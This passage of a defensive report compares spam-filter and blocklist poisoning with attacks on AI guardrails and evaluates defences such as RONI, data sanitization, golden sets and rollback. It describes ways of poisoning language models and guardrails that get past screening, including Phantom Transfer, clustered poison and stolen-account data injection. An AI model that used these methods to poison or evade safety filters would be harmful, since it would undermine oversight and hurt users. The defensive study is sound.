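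Spamhaus' *Subscription Bombing* (2016) describes an August 2016 attack in which bots entered more than 100 government email addresses into sign-up forms across the web, at over 1,000 requests a minute. Some addresses received more than 100 messages a minute and became unusable. The messages came from legitimate newsletters and websites, so the victims' filters had no obvious spammer to block.

Confirmed opt-in did not stop this. At one company, the bots signed up nine addresses about 9,000 times each, which produced 81,000 confirmation emails. Spamhaus recommended adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for bots, so that a bot's request would produce no email. About half of the messages came from new accounts on WordPress websites, so newsletter companies could not have solved the problem alone.

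Spamhaus began listing the biggest sources of this mail. Spam Resource (2016), a blog about email delivery, counted more than 50 listed companies in two weeks and warned that a Spamhaus listing "just kills your deliverability". However, Steve Linford, Spamhaus's chief executive, explained in Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus comments on subscription attack* (2016) that most of these listings named a single IP address ending in .0 and blocked none of the sender's mail. Spamhaus used them as warnings to companies it expected to act quickly. To get off the list, a company had to clean up its subscriber lists and secure its forms, according to Word to the Wise's *Subscription bombing, ESPs and Spamhaus* (2016).

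The attackers seem to have been targeting the mailboxes, and the harm to senders was a side effect. The listings had some basis, because the companies were sending unwanted mail. Krebs on Security (2016) summarised Spamhaus's reasoning that the companies had behaved like spammers by failing to check addresses. An attacker who wanted to harm a particular newsletter could have used the same method.

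### Copied verdicts

A false verdict does more damage if other companies copy it. *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, Reuters, August 2015) reported allegations by two former Kaspersky employees that the company had secretly tricked rivals' antivirus programs into classifying harmless files as malicious. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets, and said that some of the programs had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers.

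Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied that it had ever run such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false", but acknowledged an experiment in which it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' antivirus programs. In a statement quoted in MajorGeeks' *Kaspersky Denies Rumors*, the company said the files could not have caused false positives because they were clean and useless. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both firms had tested ways to expose companies that blindly accepted rivals' verdicts.

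The sabotage allegation rests on anonymous former employees, and the company disputes it. There is better evidence that copying was a known problem, since two antivirus companies had reportedly tested for it. Galloway and colleagues also got a commercial system to mark innocent domains as malicious, and warned that the error could reach other vendors because many of them use the same data.

Five vendors who agree may therefore be repeating one vendor's mistake, just as the complaints against Day's customer all came from one campaign. Even an honestly run blocklist can fail for all its users at once. Lewis and Sergeant report that some operators shut down their blocklists by listing the entire internet, sometimes without warning, and mail servers that still relied on those lists could reject all incoming mail.

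### What limited the damage

Authentication stopped spammers from using a reputable domain's score just by typing the domain into the "From" line. They had to get an account there or reuse a signed message, and the domain owner could at least act against the account.

Letting listings expire reduces false positives because IP addresses change hands. Thomas and colleagues estimated that a device used an average of 20 IP addresses in two weeks, and 66% of abusive addresses were abusive for only a day. Lewis and Sergeant found that some automatic lists were wrong more often when the last sighting of abuse was older. But Hao and colleagues noted that many spamming addresses stopped sending for weeks, presumably until their listings expired. A short expiry time works best if the operator can quickly detect and relist a sender who starts spamming again.

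Innocent senders also need a way to get off a list. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that operators answer removal requests within two days and never charge for removal. Some lists remove any address on request but limit how often anyone can ask. A spammer gains little from removal if the list catches the next batch of spam almost at once. Lewis and Sergeant base these recommendations on experience and did not test them against each other.

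The 2008 measurements support treating a listing as one signal among several. An operator who blocked every sender on SORBS would have lost nearly a tenth of legitimate mail. But the lists rarely shared false positives, while the published overlaps imply that 64% of the spam came from senders on at least two of the three larger lists. Blocking only senders on at least two of those lists would therefore have caught about as much spam as Spamhaus did alone, probably with fewer false positives.

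### Account scores, bans and shared lists in AI services

AI companies suspend accounts that break their rules, but they publish little about how they score accounts. There seems to be no documented case of someone manipulating such a score, so the comparison with email is largely inference.

Attacks that use borrowed reputation should carry over easily to AI guardrails. If a service checks established customers less strictly, an attacker has a reason to steal or buy an old account. The risk is greater if the service also uses account history to choose training data for its guardrail, for example by treating requests from accounts in good standing as examples of acceptable use. Harmful requests from a stolen account could then enter the training set labelled "safe", and the account's good history would make them less likely to be reviewed.

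Spreading abuse across many accounts works against account suspensions for the same reason it works against rate limits, so the provider would have to look for links between accounts, as EvilCohort does.

A business that offers a public chatbot is in much the same position as a newsletter with an open sign-up form. Strangers could send the chatbot harmful requests until the AI company suspended the business's account, and a competitor might want that to happen. The 2016 remedies seem suitable here too. The business could require visitors to sign in or pass a CAPTCHA, and the AI company could warn the business before suspending it.

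Banning IP addresses would cause more false positives than banning accounts. Thomas and colleagues found that 62% of the addresses used to abuse Google's services also carried legitimate traffic, often because several people shared them. An AI service that blocked these addresses would turn away many honest users, and because addresses change hands, a permanent ban would soon affect mostly people who had nothing to do with the abuse. Accounts change hands less often, so bans on them can reasonably last longer, provided that the owners of stolen accounts can appeal.

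The same study gives some idea of what AI companies might gain by sharing lists of abusive addresses. An average Google service could have blocked 14% of its abuse by using reports from the other five. The share ranged from at most 13% of Gmail spam to 43% of fake accounts. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI services, whose abusers may overlap more or less than those of Google's services.

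Guardrail developers already share lists of attack patterns as public jailbreak datasets. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged the Rome itinerary because it copied the verdict from one of these datasets, though the error was probably innocent. An attacker who got harmless prompts into a popular dataset could cause similar false positives in every guardrail that used it. Checking several datasets would help only if they had not copied the entry from one another.

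Lewis and Sergeant describe how one popular blocklist dealt with a faulty source by disconnecting it, deleting every listing that had come from it and publishing an explanation. A guardrail developer could do the same with a bad dataset, but only if they had recorded where each entry came from. GuardrailAgent looks entries up in a store, so it would recover as soon as the bad ones were deleted. A developer who had trained a guardrail on them would also have to retrain it.

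## Screening training data and checking each new version before release

Users have already felt the effects of a bad dataset by the time a developer deletes it and retrains. The operator of a filter or guardrail can stop poisoned data earlier, either by screening examples as they enter the training set or by checking each newly trained version before release. Much of the evidence on screening comes from experiments on spam filters, while most of the evidence on release checks comes from companies that describe their own practice and rarely measure how well it works against an attacker.

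### Testing a message before training on it

Along with their dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues published a defence against it called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). RONI ignores what a message looks like and measures what training on it does to the filter. For each candidate message, the procedure is:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail that already has labels, half of it spam.
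2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count the mistakes each filter makes on the 50 test messages.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the difference. Reject the candidate if it makes the filter clearly worse.

The training sets have to be small for one message to matter. A single message makes up about 5% of a set of 21, but only 0.01% of a set of 10,000, where its effect would be too small to measure.

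Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 105 dictionary attack messages and 120 ordinary spam messages. Training on any one of the attack messages made the filter classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages correctly on average, out of about 25. The largest average drop from an ordinary spam message was 4.4. Any cut-off between those two numbers would have caught every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam.

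When the group repeated this preliminary test on a larger scale, the gap was no longer clean. RONI again rejected every dictionary message, but it also rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Losing those ordinary messages did little harm, as the filter trained on the remaining mail recognised 95% of ham instead of 97% and caught 87% of spam instead of 80%.

RONI failed against focused attacks because their damage appears only on a future message. If an attacker wants to block a rival's bid and no earlier mail resembles it, the filter's classifications of the test messages hardly change. In the larger test, RONI rejected only 25% of the attack messages even when the attacker knew every word of the target, and the filter still failed to classify the target as ham 79% of the time.

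An operator who knows which messages matter could add similar ones to the test set. An organisation that votes through Helios, for example, could include the emails from its last election. Without that knowledge, the operator can only investigate after a mistake. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a targeted version of RONI that starts from a known mistake and looks for the training examples that could have caused it. Both the original and targeted versions of RONI examine examples one at a time, so they can miss poisoned examples that do harm only in combination. The attack in the same study was designed to use such combinations.

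RONI can also reject data that the filter needs. The first examples of a new kind of spam may share many words with legitimate mail, so training on them can temporarily increase mistakes. A guardrail would face the same problem with the first examples of a new jailbreak.

Mason thought RONI might be worth adding to SpamBayes to stop the less targeted attacks. He also proposed limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. An attacker who split a word list into many short messages to get round that limit would probably get past RONI too, because each message would do too little damage to notice. For a guardrail trained on machine-written variants, the nearest equivalent of the token limit is a cap on how many training examples one submission can produce.

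### What the test would cost for a language model

RONI made training SpamBayes about a hundred times slower in the group's larger test, even though that training mostly consists of counting words. Fine-tuning a language model takes far more computation. Ming and colleagues report that one training run for Sangfor's guardrail takes about 6 hours on eight H100 chips. Testing each of a round's 4,000 or so new examples with one full training run would take 24,000 hours, or about 2.7 years, on the same chips, and repeating each test five times would take almost 14 years.

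Smaller trial runs would help. Suppose the 6-hour run covers about 200,000 examples, roughly the size of Sangfor's original training set, and training time is proportional to the number of examples. A trial run on 1,000 examples would then take just under 2 minutes. Testing 4,000 candidates five times each would take 25 days, which is still far too slow for an update that currently takes 16 hours. The results might also be uninformative, because adding one example to 1,000 could change the guardrail less than the ordinary variation between two training runs.

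Testing examples in groups would be more practical. An operator could divide the 4,000 examples into 40 groups of 100 according to who submitted them, add each group to a sample of 10,000 older examples, and compare the results with a run on the sample alone. By the same estimate, those 41 runs would take about 12 hours. Group testing would also expose poison that works only in combination, if it all came from one source. However, an attacker with many accounts could spread the poison over several groups, and the operator would lose the useful examples in any rejected group.

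### Removing examples that look unusual

Data sanitization, which takes less computation, removes training examples that look unlike the rest. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested it against attackers who planned for it.

The researchers trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted word counts, on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection. They tested five ways of finding suspicious messages, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of messages with each label. One removed messages far from the average message with the same label, another removed those far from their five nearest neighbours, and a third removed those that the trained classifier fitted badly. The other two removed messages with unusual patterns across the word counts.

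Without an attack, the classifier got 3% of test messages wrong. Adding 3% poisoned data, or about 124 messages, raised the error rate to 24% even though the training data was cleaned. One of the three attacks developed in the study raised it to 13% with about 41 messages.

The attacks succeeded partly because the poisoned messages were nearly identical to one another. The nearest-neighbour method discards messages that are far from their neighbours, so it can catch a single strange message but keeps a handful that are close together. Repetition also makes the classifier fit these messages more closely, which weakens the method that discards badly fitted messages. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, because the attacker can vary each copy slightly.

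Clustering the poisoned messages does not defeat a defense based on distance from the average message, because 3% of the data can hardly move the average. Against this defense, the attacker calculated which messages would do the most damage while staying just inside the permitted distance. Koh and colleagues also proved that clustering does not weaken the attack on this kind of classifier, because copies of two distinct messages, one with each label, can have the same effect as any more varied set of the same size.

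Unlike most spammers, these attackers knew the clean training data, the test messages and the training method, and they chose the labels of their own messages. Their poison consisted of word counts that need not form readable sentences, so a person reading it might have noticed something wrong. The same approach barely affected a classifier of handwritten digits. Data cleaning also stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, which did not account for it. Cleaning therefore seems worthwhile against careless attackers, but an operator should not rely on it to stop attackers who plan for it.

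Recent results for language models are no more encouraging. Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned models to refuse requests on chosen subjects, then tried discarding the half of the training examples that the model fitted worst. This removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random. Models learn to refuse more easily than they learn to answer, so the poisoned examples did not fit worse than the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 harmless ones and tried three anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. Most versions found none of the poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of a possible 1.

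Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe the strongest recent attack of this kind in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions concisely. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the subject. The remaining answers looked like ordinary concise answers, but other models trained on them still picked up the preference. After this training, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in about half its answers to questions about its favourite things.

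Screening hardly helped. Word counts and a language-model judge each flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, and about as much harmless data, even when the researchers gave the judge a full description of the attack. Both methods were reasonable filters, since they had caught every example of an older attack that used an odd trigger word. Rewriting every answer with another model only weakened the effect, from 50% to 44% for the United Kingdom. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped one of four attacks.

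Questioning the finished model worked better. A judge suspected a problem in every test of a model with the simple preference, but also in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. The judge did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Draganov and colleagues poisoned text-generating models rather than guardrails, and their main training sets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. Their attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, while that of the hidden triggers planted by Souly and colleagues did not. Someone who controls 1% of a guardrail's training data would probably achieve little this way. The risk is greater if an attacker can tamper with a model that writes the training data, because systems such as SESG get most of each new batch from such models.

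*TraceGuard* (2026) argues that attackers can learn to suppress whatever feature a defence uses to recognise poison. It recommends looking for features that an attacker cannot remove without weakening the attack. For example, a request aimed at a particular company usually has to mention that company or something closely associated with it. Looking for such features seems a better starting point for a guardrail than a general search for strange examples.

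### Choosing which data to trust

Some defences compare new training data with a small set of examples the operator believes are clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such defences, whose performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones made one detector perform worse than guessing.

An operator who draws the trusted set from live traffic could easily include poisoned examples. If 1% of the traffic is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned example. To prevent this, people would have to check every example or take the examples from a source that the attacker cannot reach.

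*WAPP* (2026) studies what to do without a clean set when training web application firewalls, which screen requests to a website. The system learns from live traffic what normal input looks like and blocks everything else. When it learned the rules for a username field from 990 legitimate requests, without any screening of the training data, adding about 2 poisoned requests noticeably weakened the rules and adding about 5 broke them.

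The researchers then scored how trustworthy the traffic was before the system learned from it. They used seven signals, including whether existing rules had flagged a request, how many different sources had sent similar requests, and how spread out in time those requests were. The scoring raised the system's resilience from 53% to 90% on a set of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests. Resilience here combines the share of attacks the learned rules let through with the share of rules that let through at least one attack.

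The number of sources and their spread over time resemble the report caps and reporter trust that email providers use. An attacker with enough accounts and patience could imitate both. The system gave each new rule a confidence score, but the score mostly reflected how much traffic supported the rule, not whether it was safe. The researchers therefore replayed legitimate and malicious requests through the firewall before enforcing any rule.

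The results were much worse for free text. Rules learned for a free-text field let attacks through even without poisoned traffic, because legitimate users type so many different things. Guardrails almost always screen free text, so they would probably gain more from signals about who sent an example than from a definition of normal input.

### Adjusting the filter after training

If poisoned data gets into the training set anyway, the operator can try to limit its effect on the filter's verdicts. Nelson and colleagues did this by resetting SpamBayes's two cut-offs after training, a defence they called dynamic thresholds. They reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so ham should still score lower than spam even if the usual cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.9 no longer separate them.

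They trained a filter on half of the training mail and scored the other half. For any possible cut-off *t*, they calculated

*g*(*t*) = *S* / (*S* + *H*)

where *S* is the number of spam messages that score below *t* and *H* the number of ham messages that score above it. In one version they put the lower cut-off where *g* was 0.05 and the upper one where it was 0.95. At the upper cut-off, the rule therefore accepts 19 spam messages below the line for every ham message above it.

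Moving the cut-offs protected legitimate mail (ham). The filter never classified ham as spam at any size of attack, and only a moderate amount of ham became "unsure". But almost all spam became "unsure" too, even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail. Moving the cut-offs cannot separate ham from spam when their scores overlap, and a rule that allows 19 misplaced spam messages to avoid one misplaced ham message puts nearly all the spam in "unsure".

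A guardrail could send its unsure cases to a slower check or to human reviewers. If nearly every harmful request ended up there, the first check would be almost useless. An operator who resets the threshold automatically might not notice, because the false positive rate would look normal. A sudden jump in the threshold after an update would be a useful warning.

### Combining classifiers that learn from different data

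Gmail combined several kinds of detector to make evasion harder, as Bursztein described, but the benefit depends on whether the detectors make different mistakes.

If three classifiers each miss 10% of spam and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% gets past all three. But if all three learned from the same false "not spam" votes, they may miss the same campaign, and the combination would be little better than one alone. Separate training data therefore matters more against poisoning than different methods. SpamAssassin had some of this protection because nobody could change its hand-written rules by sending it mail.

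A guardrail operator could run a frozen version alongside the one that learns online. If either can block a request, an attacker who has poisoned the online version must still evade the frozen one. This gives no protection against poisoning that causes false positives, since the poisoned version can still block harmless requests on its own. The combination also inherits the ordinary false positives of both versions. Requiring both to agree before blocking would prevent the poisoned version from blocking harmless requests on its own, but it would let an attacker get harmful requests through by poisoning only the online version.

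*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes another way to get independent judgements, a method other researchers proposed for detecting network intrusions. The operator trains a small model on data from each of several separate periods and lets the models vote on which training examples look suspicious. A short attack affects only the models from one or two periods, so the others can outvote them. The method needs reliable dates for the training data, and a patient attacker could poison every period equally.

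### Golden sets

Bursztein recommends testing each new classifier before release on a golden set of known attacks and ordinary content, which it must classify correctly. He wants the set to represent the system's real use, so that the operator notices a serious loss of accuracy before users do. He reports no case of a golden set stopping an attack.

A random sample of traffic makes a poor golden set if the damage is narrow. If poisoning changes the verdict on 1 message in 10,000, the chance that a random test set of 1,000 contains at least one such message is

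1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 = 0.095

or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the test set would need about 30,000 messages. Finding one affected message may not be enough either. One mistake in 1,000 lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and release thresholds such as SESG's would easily allow that.

Choosing the test messages by topic works better. Suppose a golden set has 20 harmless requests about each of 500 likely targets, such as companies and medicines. If a poisoned guardrail blocks nearly every request about one of them, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.2 percentage points, but accuracy on that topic falls almost to zero. The operator would notice the drop if the test reported accuracy for each topic separately.

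This protects only the topics on the list, but a hidden trigger could be any phrase. Attackers can also plan for accuracy tests. In the attack in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, the attacker estimates how much the poison would reduce overall performance in order to avoid a noticeable drop.

The set also needs regular additions, because new kinds of abuse keep appearing. If those additions come from live traffic or user reports, an attacker may be able to influence the test as well as the training data. The operator should check each addition more carefully than an ordinary training example, which is practical because there are far fewer additions.

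### Comparing the new version with the old one

Bursztein also suggests comparing each new classifier with its predecessor. In a dark launch, both versions classify the same live traffic but only the old version's decisions take effect, as in Anthropic's shadow tests. Backtesting compares the two versions on stored traffic. An A/B test applies the new version's decisions to a fraction of live traffic.

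The verdicts that change between versions are more informative than the totals. The poisoned guardrail described earlier blocks 98% of requests about one company but hardly changes the overall false positive rate. If 100 of a service's million daily conversations mention the company, the update changes 98 of those verdicts. If the two versions also disagree about 300 other conversations for ordinary reasons, about a quarter of the changed verdicts involve the company, and a person who read a few dozen of them would probably notice.

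An update is meant to change some verdicts, so reviewers have to decide which changes are improvements. They can reduce this work by grouping similar conversations, as SESG does when it looks for new kinds of harm.

This comparison would reveal most attacks that block a legitimate topic people are already asking about. It cannot reveal a hidden trigger phrase that nobody has used yet, because both versions give the same verdicts until the phrase appears in traffic. It also doesn't help much if the old version is already poisoned in the same way. To catch slow changes, the operator could also compare the new version against a much older one.

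### Staged release and rollback

Bad updates reach email users even without an attacker. AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024) reproduces a notice in which Microsoft blamed the false flags on a recent change to its model for screening outgoing mail. In February 2026, the same business email service quarantined legitimate messages because changing detection criteria had wrongly marked their links as phishing, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026).

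A staged release limits the number of people affected by such a mistake. The operator gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, waits for problems and then expands. This works well for faults that affect many people but can be slow to reveal rarer ones. The company in the example appears in 100 conversations a day, so on average only one of those would reach the new version each day during the first stage. A dark launch on all traffic would find the fault sooner without blocking anyone. However, a staged release lets real users complain, and they may recognise a wrong refusal that the operator's reviewers would miss.

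Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a release goes wrong. Bursztein advises operators to prepare controls that can delay or halt processing while they find the fault, and to decide in advance whom to call. An email provider can also repair some of the damage by rescanning the quarantine folder and delivering the messages that the faulty filter blocked by mistake. A chat service cannot take back a harmful answer, though it can restore access for a user it wrongly refused.

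Rolling back an update also undoes any fixes it made. The earlier version may be vulnerable to the jailbreak that prompted the update, so the operator may need a temporary rule to block it. The operator must also choose a version from before the poisoning began, which could be several releases back.

### Removing a bad round

The retraining method determines how much work a later repair takes, for example when an operator discovers after six rounds of updates to a guardrail that someone poisoned the third.

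If each version continued from the one before it, the third through sixth versions may all carry the effect. Deleting the bad examples does not change these models, so the operator has to go back to the second version and repeat the last three rounds in order. An operator who did not keep the second version would have to start from the beginning.

Retraining from a clean base model removes the effects of a poisoned round only if the operator also deletes that round's data. If the third of six rounds were poisoned, Sangfor, which retrains from the base model each time, could delete that round's data and train once on the other five. Returning to the fifth version would not help, because it also learned from the third round. The seventh version would learn the poison again unless Sangfor had removed the data.

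Even then, some influence could remain in SESG, because poisoned versions would have helped select the data for rounds four to six. The effect would probably be small, but a careful operator would repeat the selection with a clean version.

As with a bad public dataset, the operator can find the examples to remove only with a record of their sources, which must also cover the variants that a language model wrote. Removal is easier in SpamBayes because it stores only counts. If the user still has a bad message, the program can subtract its words from those counts and return to exactly the state it would have been in if it had never trained on the message.

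### The defences compared

The table includes the main defences from earlier sections. "Live use" means an operator has described using the defence, not that anyone has measured its effect on attackers.

| Defence | Attack it stops or limits | Evidence | Known failure | Form in an AI guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | Dictionary attack | Experiment | Focused attacks, and poison that works only in combination | Trial training runs with and without each source's examples |
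| Limit on tokens learned per message | Dictionary attack | Argument | Many short messages with well-chosen words | Cap on training examples from one submission |
| Removal of unusual examples | Poison made without regard to defences | Experiment | Clustered poison, or poison that looks ordinary | Anomaly detector or language-model judge for training data |
| Trust signals from traffic | Poison from few sources or in short bursts | Experiment on a web firewall | Free text, and patient attackers with many accounts | Preference for examples from many established customers |
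| Report caps and reporter trust | False reports | Experiment | Many accounts, or long periods of honest reporting | Limits on each user's influence, with review of flags and appeals |
| Limits on probing | Evasion by repeated tests | Live use | Tests spread over many accounts | Limits on refusals per user, and uniform refusal messages |
| Human confirmation | Crude poisoning of new training topics | Live use | Untested against careful attackers | Review before data generation, as at Sangfor |
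| Dynamic thresholds | False positives from a dictionary attack | Experiment | Almost all spam becomes "unsure" | New cut-offs after each update, with an alarm for large changes |
| Combined classifiers | Evasion, and poisoning of one classifier | Live use for evasion, argument for poisoning | Shared training data, and added false positives | A frozen guardrail beside the one that learns online |
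| Golden set | Broad damage, and narrow damage to listed topics | Live use | Unlisted topics and hidden triggers | Harmful and harmless requests, with results for each topic |
| Comparison with the previous version | Changed verdicts on current traffic | Live use | Triggers nobody has used yet, and poison in both versions | Shadow mode, with review of changed verdicts |
| Staged release and rollback | Harm from faults that users notice | Argument from operators' experience | Rare faults, and harmful answers already given | Release to a small share of users, with old versions kept ready |
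| Retraining from a clean base without the bad data | Poison discovered after release | Live use for the retraining, argument for the removal | Bad data that nobody has identified | Records that link each example to its source |
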